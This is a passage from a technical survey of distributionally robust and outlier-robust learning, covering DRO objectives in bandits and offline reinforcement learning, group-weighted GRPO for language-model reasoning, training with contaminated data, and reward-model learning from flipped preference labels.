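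The same researchers trained policies to choose among three assets. The first had a mean return of 1. The second had the highest mean, 4, and a wide spread. The third had a mean of 3, never returned less than 1 and occasionally paid very large amounts, which made its variance infinite. A policy trained on the mean minus the downside deviation chose the third asset. A policy trained on the mean minus the standard deviation chose the first, although the third offers at least as good a chance of beating any given return. The standard-deviation penalty gives negative weight to returns far above the mean, so the policy learns to avoid them. DRO weights are never negative, so DRO cannot penalise high returns in this way.

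In problems with many steps, the adversary can reweight each transition between states, which changes how often the policy reaches each state. Tamar and colleagues sample trajectories from the reweighted process, which requires a simulator. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) describes a way to use ordinary samples by estimating how much more or less often the worst-case process visits each state and correcting the samples by that ratio.

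### Learning from logged decisions

The loop also requires fresh responses from the current policy. In medicine or advertising, trying every intermediate policy may be dangerous or expensive, and the learner has only a log of past decisions. The standard model of this setting is the contextual bandit, in which a policy receives a context, takes one action and gets one reward. A language model that answers a prompt once is also a policy in a contextual bandit.

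Importance weighting estimates a new policy's value from such a log. Each record in which the old policy $\pi_0$ chose action $a$ in context $x$ gets the weight $\omega=\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The average of $\omega$ times the reward is an unbiased estimate, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one takes. The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the old one took 1% of the time. Only about 100 of 10,000 records are then relevant, and each has a weight of 100. If the action succeeds half the time, the standard error is about seven percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 trials of the new policy itself. A learner who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance.

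Sakhi, Faury and Vasile (2020), in *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness*, use DRO against this. The adversary reweights the records after importance weighting, so the gradient contains both sets of weights:

$$\sum_i q_i^*\,\omega_i\,r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the adversary reduces the weight of the records with the largest $\omega_i r_i$. The estimate falls most for a policy that relies on a few heavily weighted successes. With a chi-squared set of radius 3.84/n (about 0.0004 for 10,000 records), the range from the worst-case to the best-case estimate contains the policy's true value with 95% confidence in large samples. This set covers sampling error and shrinks as the log grows, so it gives no lasting protection against contamination or shift.

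An uncertainty set for distribution shift keeps the same radius however much data is logged. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) studies a KL set around the joint distribution of contexts and rewards. The KL dual from the previous section, with the sign changed for rewards, gives a policy's worst-case value as $\max_{\alpha>0}\,-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-R/\alpha}]-\alpha\rho$, where R is the reward the policy would earn in the logged environment. Earlier work by Si and colleagues estimated the expectation with importance ratios divided by their sum. The division matters more here than in ordinary evaluation because, if the raw ratios average less than $e^{-\rho}$, the estimated objective grows without bound as α increases.

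Si and colleagues also assumed that the learner knows the old policy's probabilities, which many logs do not include. Kallus and colleagues instead estimate those probabilities and combine the estimate with a model of the outcomes. The errors of the two models multiply, so regret can still shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ even when each model's error shrinks more slowly than that. This method requires extra modelling because the outcome model depends on α, and the best α differs from policy to policy.

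In *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) determine how fast regret can shrink when the learner uses separate transport sets for contexts and rewards. The developer chooses the transport costs, so a clinician could assign a high cost to a change from "conscious" to "impaired" and a low cost to a small change in age. Their algorithm estimates the worst-case reward of each action in each context, subtracts a penalty for scarce data, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value over contexts. With 24 combinations of context and action, rewards between 0 and 1 and a confidence setting of δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.30 for a combination with 100 records and 0.10 for one with 1,000.

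For rewards between 0 and D, the regret is at most a constant times

$$D\,C\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\sup_{P}\sum_x\frac{P(x)}{\sqrt{P_0(x)}}\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(a\mid x)}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ count the contexts and actions, $P_0$ is the logged distribution of contexts, P ranges over the context set and $\pi^*$ is the best robust policy. The result is minimax-optimal, meaning that for every learner there are problems on which its regret is at least a smaller constant times the same expression. Earlier guarantees for such two-part sets required the log to cover every action in every context, while this one requires it to cover every context but only the actions that $\pi^*$ uses. The learner still needs many more records when those actions are rare in the log. With a single context, C is 10 if the old policy took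 the best action 1% of the time and 2 if it took it 25% of the time, so the rarer action needs 25 times as many records for the same bound.

In this algorithm, the context set doesn't matter if the policy can act independently in each context. The best action in a context is then the one with the highest penalised reward there, whatever the mix of contexts. The two objectives disagreed about policies A and B only because the same p applied to common and rare prompts. Under either objective, a policy that could recognise rare prompts would play A on common ones and B on rare ones.

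Luong and colleagues tested both situations. On click logs from a fashion retailer, where the policy was unrestricted, their learner reached estimated click rates of 1.8% to 2.2%, at most 0.08 percentage points above an earlier method with Wasserstein sets. On data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, they capped the average use of heparin at 30%, so giving more to one group of patients could leave less for others. They trained on most countries and tested on four others. Under the robust policy, an estimated 43.4% of patients were alive and independent after six months, compared with 36.3% for the same learner with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 points. The reward set they selected lowers every estimate by 0.05, stopping at zero, so most of the difference probably comes from the context set. These results concern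 changes after logging, and the theory assumes that the log itself is accurate.

### A robust update that becomes imitation

When actions have later consequences, a log no longer directly records how good each action was. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed log of such problems, often uses a critic and an actor. The critic estimates each action's long-run value, usually underestimating it, and the actor, which is the policy itself, moves towards actions with high estimates. An established update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta f(s,a))$, where f is the critic's estimate in state s. This update changes the policy in each state separately, which a neural network cannot do because it uses the same parameters for all states.

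Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, show that this sharing can make the update fail. They construct a problem in which the natural extension of the update, averaged over the logged states, has a regret of at least ½ at almost every step, even with an accurate critic and unlimited data. The average can improve because of gains in states that are common in the log, even while the policy gets worse in states that a good policy would visit often.

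Their robust update targets this mismatch. After a step ηv, the log-probability of an action changes by about $\eta\,v\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Ideally this change would be proportional to the action's advantage A(s,a), the amount by which it beats the current policy's average in that state. The difference between the two, averaged over the states and actions of a good comparator policy, adds to the regret. The learner does not know how often the comparator visits each state, but assumes that this frequency is at most C times the frequency in the log. It therefore picks v to minimise

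$$\max_{w}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[w(s,a)\,\big(A(s,a)-v\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)\big]\Big|,\qquad 0\le w\le C,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[w]=1.$$

These are the capped weights of the inverse set, with C in place of 1/(1 − ε). At C = 5, the worst case is the average error over the most extreme fifth of the log. The problem is convex in v, so standard solvers can handle it, but the learner needs a fairly accurate value for C.

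Now suppose that the log comes from the comparator itself. Then C = 1, every weight must equal 1, and v only has to satisfy

$$v\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[A(s,a)].$$

The expectation on the left is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the logged actions. Following it is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in the log. The critic now supplies a single number, which can change the length of the step but not which actions the step favours. Copying is enough to meet the update's guarantee, which is only that the policy will do about as well as the comparator. In a small test by Li, Jiang and Zhang, the robust update converged to the comparator, which was not optimal. A least-squares version, which fits the advantage of each action separately, ended at a worse policy.

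### Group weights in training for reasoning

Developers train language models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples several responses to each prompt and scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below that prompt's average. GRPO normally weights all prompts equally and samples the same number of responses for each. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents one method that changes the weights and another that changes the number of responses.

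During training, both methods group prompts into ten difficulty bins using a running estimate of each prompt's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a margin, so noise does not move it back and forth. Grouping limits the adversary to ten weights, each based on many prompts.

The first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a smoothed average loss for each bin and multiplies the standardised scores in that bin by $\exp(0.65\times\text{loss})$, up to a cap of 15. A bin whose loss is 1 higher gets 1.9 times the weight. The second method, Rollout-GDRO, does not change the weights. It varies the number of responses per prompt from about two to about twelve, while keeping the average at four. If the noise in a bin's gradient has variance $v_b$ per response, the total noise is lowest when the number of responses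 is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many responses.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on 14,100 mathematics problems and compared their best checkpoints on reasoning benchmarks with the best from ordinary GRPO. The table gives pass@8.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
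| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points (9% to 13% relative), but they may not come from protection against a worst case. Rollout-GDRO did about as well as Prompt-GDRO without putting extra weight on any prompts, which suggests that less noisy gradients can explain much of the improvement. Later in training, Prompt-GDRO also put most of its weight on bins 6 to 8, where the model finds a correct answer in 60% to 90% of its sets of eight attempts, rather than on the prompts it fails most. GRPO's scoring partly explains this. If all the responses to a prompt fail, they have the same reward and every standardised score is zero, so even a weight of 15 adds no reward signal.

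In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised single-attempt accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. This is better evidence for the worst-case objective because it measures the worst group directly. The researchers did not combine the two methods or test them systematically under distribution shift. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes scores and weights took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 with GRPO.

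### Bias, noise and perfect fit

Step 3 of the loop finds the worst case within a small batch, which is milder on average than the worst case over all the data. Suppose 10% of records have a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and the objective is the average loss over the worst 10%. Over the whole dataset, the objective is 1. In a batch of ten, the worst 10% is a single record, and the batch contains a record with a loss of 1 only 65% of the time, so the objective's average value is 0.65. With batches of 100, the average is 0.88.

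Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for bounded losses this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where α is the share of records in the tail and n is now the batch size. The bound can greatly overstate the bias, which was negligible at batches of ten in their experiments with linear image classifiers. A learner can also avoid the bias by training the unknowns of the dual formula along with the policy, as Sakhi and colleagues do, because the dual is an ordinary average over records. However, Levy and colleagues warn that the dual makes training unstable for a chi-squared set with a fixed radius.

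Unequal weights also make the gradient noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer records. In the forward-set example, each common record counts 0.8 times and each rare one 2.8 times, so 1,000 records carry about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones. For the average over the worst share α, Levy and colleagues prove a variance bound proportional to 1/(αn). Focusing on the worst 10% can therefore require batches ten times as large for the same precision. They also tried an estimator that removes most of the batch bias, but its extra noise made it worse in practice than plain batches of a well-chosen size.

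Larger batches and better estimators do not help when the model fits every training record, because its loss is then close to zero on all of them, and so is the worst-case loss over any reweighting. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied group DRO to large networks (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2020). Group DRO did little for the worst group on new data until they added strong regularisation, such as a larger parameter penalty or early stopping, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

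When linear regression has more parameters than records, weighting the records differently need not change the final model. Under squared error, each record's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so training that starts from zero can reach only combinations of the input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits every record, and training to the end reaches it under any fixed positive weights. The weights change which records the model fits first, so they affect the result only if training stops early or a penalty prevents a perfect fit.

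## Corruption before training and change after it

Worst-case training helps if the cases it emphasises become more common after release, but does harm if those cases are mistakes in the data. Blanchet and colleagues derive one objective for change after training and another for corrupted data, based on whether the learner or the adversary acts first.

### Who moves last

The learner cannot respond to changes that occur after it has chosen a policy. An attacker may have studied the policy to find inputs on which it fails, or the change may happen to suit the policy badly. The learner therefore has to prepare for the worst case in advance, which is the min-max problem of DRO. Blanchet and colleagues group sampling error with these later changes, because overfitting does harm only when the policy is applied to new data.

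Contamination reverses the order. The damage is already in the data when the learner first sees them, and the learner can choose any procedure $\hat\theta$ for turning damaged data into a policy. If $\mathcal A(P_{\text{clean}})$ is the set of distributions that contamination can produce, the game is

$$\sup_{P_{\text{train}}\in\mathcal A(P_{\text{clean}})}\ \inf_{\hat\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}\sim P_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_{\text{clean}}}\,\ell\big(\hat\theta(\hat P_n),\xi\big)\Big].$$

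Since the learner moves last, there is some hope of undoing the damage. Blanchet and colleagues define a rectification set $\mathcal R(\hat P_n)$, which holds the distributions that the data might have followed before contamination, and let the learner choose the most favourable one:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

This is the best-case, or optimistic, formulation. The game motivates it but does not prove it right. Taken literally, the game lets the learner pick a procedure tailored to $P_{\text{clean}}$, which no real learner knows. It also does not guarantee that the distribution with the lowest loss is the clean one.

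### Ten comparisons, one of them flipped

Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.2 on each of nine comparisons and 3.0 on a tenth, whose label someone flipped. The learner sets ε = 0.1 and restricts every distribution to the observed comparisons.

| Objective | Weight on the flipped comparison | Objective value | Net pull in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.100 | 0.480 | +0.068 |
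| Forward set, worst case | 0.190 | 0.732 | −0.034 |
| Inverse set, worst case | 0.111 | 0.511 | +0.056 |
| Inverse set, best case | 0 | 0.200 | +0.181 |

The forward set describes future additions. It scales every old weight to 90% of its value, and its worst case puts the remaining 10% on the comparison with the highest loss, which then has a weight of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. The inverse set describes possible clean sources and caps every weight at 1/9. Its worst case therefore drops a correct comparison, while its best case drops the flipped one and recovers the clean average of 0.20.

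The last column shows how these weights affect training. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient of a comparison's loss ℓ with respect to its reward margin has magnitude $1-e^{-\ell}$, which is 0.18 for each correct comparison and 0.95 for the flipped one. Suppose one parameter raises the margin on the nine correct comparisons and lowers it on the flipped one at the same rate. Under averaging, the weighted gradients total 0.163 for the nine correct comparisons and 0.095 for the flipped one, so the parameter still moves in the right direction. Under the forward worst case, they are 0.147 and 0.181, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

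Averaging is fairly robust here because the force from any one comparison never exceeds 1, however badly the comparison fits. A single flipped label can therefore do only limited harm under this loss, unless the objective increases its weight.

### When the misfit is genuine

Suppose instead that nobody flipped the tenth label. It belongs to the only comparison about drug doses, the annotator was right, and the reward model is wrong. The weights and objective values in the table stay the same, but the average of 0.48 is now correct. The best case discards the only evidence of the failure and gives 0.20. Nothing in training then pushes down the loss on that comparison, so it remains the worst-fitting one and is left out again at the next step. The best case over this set ignores a tenth of the weight even when the data are clean.

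The starting point can also determine which records the best case drops. Suppose six correct records have the value 0 and four false ones have the value 10, and the learner wants the number with the smallest average squared error after dropping the four records that fit worst. The right answer is 0. A learner who starts from 10 drops four of the correct records and averages the rest to get 6.7. The correct records still fit worst, so the procedure stops there. Averaging and DRO cannot get stuck at a suboptimal answer in this way when the losses are convex, but the best case minimises over both the policy and the weights, which is generally not a convex problem.

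A learner can also move suspicious records instead of deleting them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a rectification set that contains every distribution within a transport budget δ of the data. Moving a record from z′ to z uses $\|z-z'\|^r$ of the budget, with r between 0 and 1, so long moves use relatively little. At r = ½, moving one record by 100 uses 10, while moving a hundred records by 1 each uses 100. With squared distance, the same two changes would use 10,000 and 100, so the repair that uses the least budget shifts every record slightly, including the good ones.

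For a centre θ estimated with the loss $\|\theta-z\|$, moving a record at distance d all the way to θ removes a loss of d and uses $d^r$ of the budget, so each unit of budget reduces the loss by $d^{1-r}$. This reduction is largest for the farthest record. The best case therefore moves records onto θ, starting with the farthest, until the budget runs out. With no budget, the estimate is the median. The researchers choose δ by cross-validation. They tested the method on option-implied volatility surfaces, which show how much price movement the market expects for each strike price and expiry date. According to financial theory, these surfaces should be smooth. Compared with baseline methods, the fitted surfaces were 30.4% smoother and their average percentage error was 6.3% lower. Smoothness was a useful check because the researchers knew in advance what clean data should look like.

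### What justifies the optimism

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the best-case formulation is "antithetical to a robust formulation". Its supporters justify it by showing that it reproduces respected procedures from robust statistics, such as estimators that leave out the worst-fitting records. Chan and colleagues want a justification from first principles rather than from resemblance to existing methods.

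They begin with a confidence set, which should contain the clean distribution with high probability under any total variation contamination of size ε. The candidates are all the distributions P for which some intermediate distribution Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)\le r\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon.$$

The KL condition accounts for sampling error, and the total variation condition accounts for contamination. As n grows, the probability that the set misses the clean distribution falls at least roughly as fast as $e^{-rn}$. Chan and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same coverage gives a smaller set, provided the rule varies continuously with the data.

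Even this smallest set has the weaknesses of an ordinary total variation set. The worst case is infinite for an unbounded loss, and for a bounded loss it emphasises badly fitting records. Contamination is one cause, and the direction of the KL divergence is another. The divergence here runs from the data to the candidate, the reverse of the direction used earlier, so candidates may contain points that nobody has observed. Even at ε = 0, the set includes mixtures with weight $e^{-r}$ on the data and the rest on an arbitrary point, because these lie exactly at divergence r.

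Chan and colleagues attribute the problem to assuming nothing about the clean source. If any distribution could be clean, an extreme record could always be genuine, so there is no basis for removing it. If the clean source is known to belong to a particular family, most of the strange candidates are ruled out, and outliers no longer determine the worst case over the rest.

Suppose that clean height records follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 7 cm, and that a clerk corrupts 1% of the entries. With unlimited data, the true distribution and every candidate lie within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the recorded distribution, so any candidate is at most 0.02 from the truth. Since both are normal with a standard deviation of 7 cm, their means differ by at most 0.35 cm. This limit is the same whether the clerk enters 17,000 cm or 17 million.

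Chan and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of bell-shaped families with an unknown centre, their set is never wider than the confidence interval built on Huber's 1964 estimator, the classical tool for this problem. The two have the same width in the least favourable case. A learner can therefore handle past corruption with a min-max objective, provided the set excludes implausible clean sources.

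This weakens the simple rule that past corruption calls for min-min. When corruption precedes training, removing the bad records would help, but the learner can identify them only with knowledge of the clean source. That knowledge is limited for preference data, because Bradley–Terry restricts how often a label should disagree with the rewards, but the rewards are unknown.

### Three methods for both problems

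Often the training data contain errors and conditions change after training. The goal is then to remove bad records and protect the hard cases that remain, and the order of these two steps matters.

To guard against distribution shift, a learner might minimise the average loss over the worst tenth of its training comparisons. Suppose that, of twenty comparisons, seventeen have a loss of 0.2, two are difficult but genuine with a loss of 1.0, and one has a flipped label and a loss of 3.0. The worst tenth is then the flipped comparison and one difficult one, with an average loss of 2.0. If the learner first drops the worst 5%, it removes the flipped comparison, and the worst tenth of the remaining data has an average loss of 1.0, which is the correct value for the clean data.

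Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, turned this order into a training objective. DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, and it minimises

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P')\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],\qquad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P.$$

Here P′ is a possible clean source and $\tilde P$ is whatever the contamination added. In each batch, the algorithm sorts the records by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses, computes worst-case weights on the rest and takes a gradient step. The distance D is a φ-divergence, so the worst case only reweights the remaining records.

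Zhai and colleagues were motivated by an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, in which two forms of DRO gave lower and far less stable accuracy than averaging. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time taking out the 200 that an ordinary model fitted worst, and DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, averaging did slightly worse and both forms of DRO did much worse. The label flips are stronger evidence than the removals, because removing the records with the highest losses may also have removed difficult genuine cases and made the task easier.

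DORO's guarantee limits how far the worst-case loss on the clean distribution can exceed its best possible value. If the loss has a bounded moment of order 2k, this excess is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$ for the average over the worst share of records, and a constant times $\varepsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$ for a chi-squared set. Zhai and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. With bounded fourth moments (k = 2) and ε = 1%, the two powers of ε are 0.03 and 0.32, so the chi-squared objective is much more sensitive to contamination. The guarantee applies to the exact minimiser, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the batch algorithm finds it.

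The experiments used COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a photograph shows someone with blond hair, and in CivilComments whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any predefined group, demographic or otherwise.

| Training objective | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
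| Worst share of records | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| Worst share, after trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared worst case | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared, after trimming | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons, although some of the gains on the two larger datasets are within the margin of error. The researchers chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels that a developer may not have. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels.

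Trimming too much data can also harm a group that the worst-case step is supposed to protect. The theory requires the trimming share, ε, to be at least the true rate of corruption, which gives developers a reason to set it high. On CelebA, however, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.5% and fell when Zhai and colleagues trimmed more. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of that dataset, so trimming 1% could in principle remove all of it.

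Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, keep a single min-max problem and change the distance instead. Their distance $W_p^\varepsilon$ ignores the share ε of probability that is most expensive to transport and measures how far the rest must move. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal G:\ W_p^\varepsilon(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],$$

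where $\mathcal G$ contains only distributions with a plausible spread. There is no separate trimming step. The set allows for some small errors in every record and arbitrary errors in a few, and $\mathcal G$ rules out clean sources that would have to contain absurd values.

The dual form shows how this works. Nietert and colleagues first compute a rough centre $z_0$ by trimming the extreme values of each coordinate. For a given loss, the worst case then equals

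$$\inf_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\ \lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+T_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda_1\|z-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|z-\xi\|^p\big\}\Big],$$

where σ limits the spread around $z_0$ and $T_{1-\varepsilon}$ is again the average over the worst share 1 − ε. A far outlier faces a penalty either way. If it stays where it is, it pays for its distance from the centre, and if it moves inwards, it pays for the journey. Once the penalties outweigh its high loss, it falls among the records that $T_{1-\varepsilon}$ leaves out.

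If the data have d dimensions and a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, the excess loss on the clean distribution is at most a constant times

$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

where L is the steepest slope of the best policy's loss. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. The dependence on dimension is costly. At ε = 1%, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 1 for a hundred dimensions and 10 for ten thousand. If the best policy's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces d in the bound.

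They tested the method on linear regression in ten dimensions. They corrupted a tenth of the records by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the outputs by −64, then compared the method with standard Wasserstein DRO over 20 runs, on samples of 10 to 100 records. The new method had low excess loss whenever the corruption rate it assumed, ε, was at least the true rate, including when it was twice that rate. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers designed the corruption so that standard Wasserstein DRO's excess loss grows without limit as the multiplier increases.

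Li and colleagues argue that this formulation suits outliers in future conditions better than outliers in the training data. If ρ shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a variant of the average over the worst 1 − ε of the records, which drops the best-fitting records. A guarantee can still hold because the limit on spread keeps distant outliers from dominating. This limit gives less protection against a flipped label, which turns one plausible comparison into another and may not change the spread much.

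Their own formulation, in 2025, separates the two problems completely. The ambiguity set surrounds the clean distribution, which the learner must estimate from an ε-corrupted sample:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_1(P_{\text{clean}},Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

Li and colleagues think any such method should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data at ρ = 0 and to ordinary DRO at ε = 0, and this one does. For linear models with fixed labels and a convex loss whose steepest slope is ζ, the worst case again reduces to a penalty on the parameters, here ρζ‖θ‖ with the appropriate norm. The learner then only has to estimate the clean average.

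At each step, the algorithm takes a robust average of the inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a bounded coefficient that tracks the slope of the loss on that record. Using a robust average instead of a plain one reduces the influence of records that increase the spread too much in some direction. Unlike with DORO's trimming, a high loss alone does not remove a record. The algorithm then takes a step on θ, updates the coefficients and repeats.

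The resulting error in the worst-case objective is at most a constant times $\|\theta^*\|\,\sigma\,\zeta\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\theta^*$ is the best parameter vector and σ bounds the standard deviation of the inputs. The dimension d does not appear in this bound, although the sample size must grow roughly in proportion to d/ε. The factor $\sqrt\varepsilon$ arises because corrupted records can look genuine. An adversary can place a share ε of the records at a distance of $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the mean, which shifts the mean by $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ but adds only about σ² to the variance. At ε = 1%, these records lie ten standard deviations from the mean and shift it by a tenth of a standard deviation. Given only a bound on the standard deviation, a learner cannot safely discard them, since clean data could also contain rare values of that size.

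The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and its results do not extend to neural networks. DORO has been run on neural networks, but there is no guarantee that its algorithm reaches the intended solution. A developer training a language model therefore has to choose between DORO, which has evidence from related tasks, and a method that is better justified but designed for a much simpler kind of model.

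### Limiting the influence of one reward

A learner can also keep the objective unchanged and limit how much any one record affects the update. Two papers from 2026 apply this approach to rewards.

GRPO's standardised scores depend on the average and standard deviation of a group's rewards, and one false reward can distort both. In a group of 16, adding Δ to one reward moves the average by Δ/16 and, if Δ is large, raises the standard deviation to about 0.24 Δ. The response with that reward then scores close to $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9, and the other fifteen score near −0.26. The update therefore strongly favours that response and hardly distinguishes between the rest.

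In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed one reward at a time in 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses and measured how far each group's centre moved. To compute their robust centre, they split a group into blocks, find a centre for each block that extreme values barely affect, and combine the results. Moving one reward by 16σ shifted the ordinary mean by 1.000σ and the robust centre by 0.060σ.

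A better centre was not enough. The false reward still inflated the standard deviation, and only 3.5% of the original contrast between the clean responses survived, about the same as with the ordinary mean. The researchers therefore also pass each distance u from the centre through

$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}},$$

which leaves 0.1 almost unchanged and turns 18.6, the size of this shift, into 0.999. With this cap, 52% of the contrast survived. The test was severe, because σ is the standard deviation over all saved rewards and is about seven times the typical spread within a group. At a milder shift of 4σ, the capped method kept 53% of the contrast and the standard one 14.5%. The cap has a cost when an extreme reward is genuine, since it also reduces the lead of a response that really is far better than the others.

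They then trained two language models on mathematics problems without adding false rewards. The baseline was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the new and old policies over whole responses instead of single tokens. The full method had a higher average score than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and reward type. For Qwen3-4B-Base with a learned reward model, the average gain across five benchmarks was 4.0 percentage points. The robust rewards alone gave a gain of 1.0 point, and a second change alone, which limits the effect of single tokens on the comparison between policies, gave 2.2 points. Protection against bad rewards therefore probably accounts for only a minor part of the improvement.

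*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies problems in which actions have later consequences. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves one entry towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A false reward corrupts one entry directly, and the error then spreads to others because later updates use that entry to compute their targets.

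Their algorithm collects a batch of experience, groups the rewards by state and action, and updates the whole table once per batch. Within each group, it uses half of the rewards to set a low and a high cut-off, moves any reward in the other half that falls outside them to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half. It also limits the estimated values of next states, but with cut-offs known in advance, because it keeps every entry of the table within a fixed range.

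Let $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_S$ be the probabilities that a reward and an observed next state are false. The largest error in the table is then at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over T steps, plus a constant times the larger of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\tilde\sigma\,\varepsilon_S}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean rewards, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the larger of that bound and the bound on their mean. The result does not depend on the size of the false rewards. As before, the reward term contains a square root because rare genuine rewards may be large. Next-state values have a fixed range, which gives the smaller factor $\varepsilon_S$. When only the rewards are corrupted, the first term matches the known lower bound.

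In simulations with 100 states, Maity and Mitra replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the rewards with −1,000,000 and the same share of observed next states with random ones. Replacing even 0.1% of the rewards lowers the average observed reward by about 1,000, while the true average rewards were at most 10. Ordinary Q-learning failed, but the batch method stayed close to the correct values.

Earlier bounds suggested that corruption does more damage when the learner rarely visits some states. The new bound removes that effect from the corruption term, but it relies on Huber's model, in which false rewards occur at random and the adversary chooses only their values. An adversary who could also choose when to corrupt rewards might concentrate all the false rewards on one rarely visited state, where even a small number could form a majority.

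## Learning a reward model from corrupted comparisons

Ordinary reward-model training gives a comparison with a flipped label the same weight as any other. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, but more on which ones. Random flips mostly weaken the preferences the model learns, while flips that follow a pattern can reverse them.

### Random flips shrink reward gaps

Let p be the probability that careful annotators would prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. If every label then flips with the same probability ε, $y_1$ appears in the data as the winner with probability

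$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

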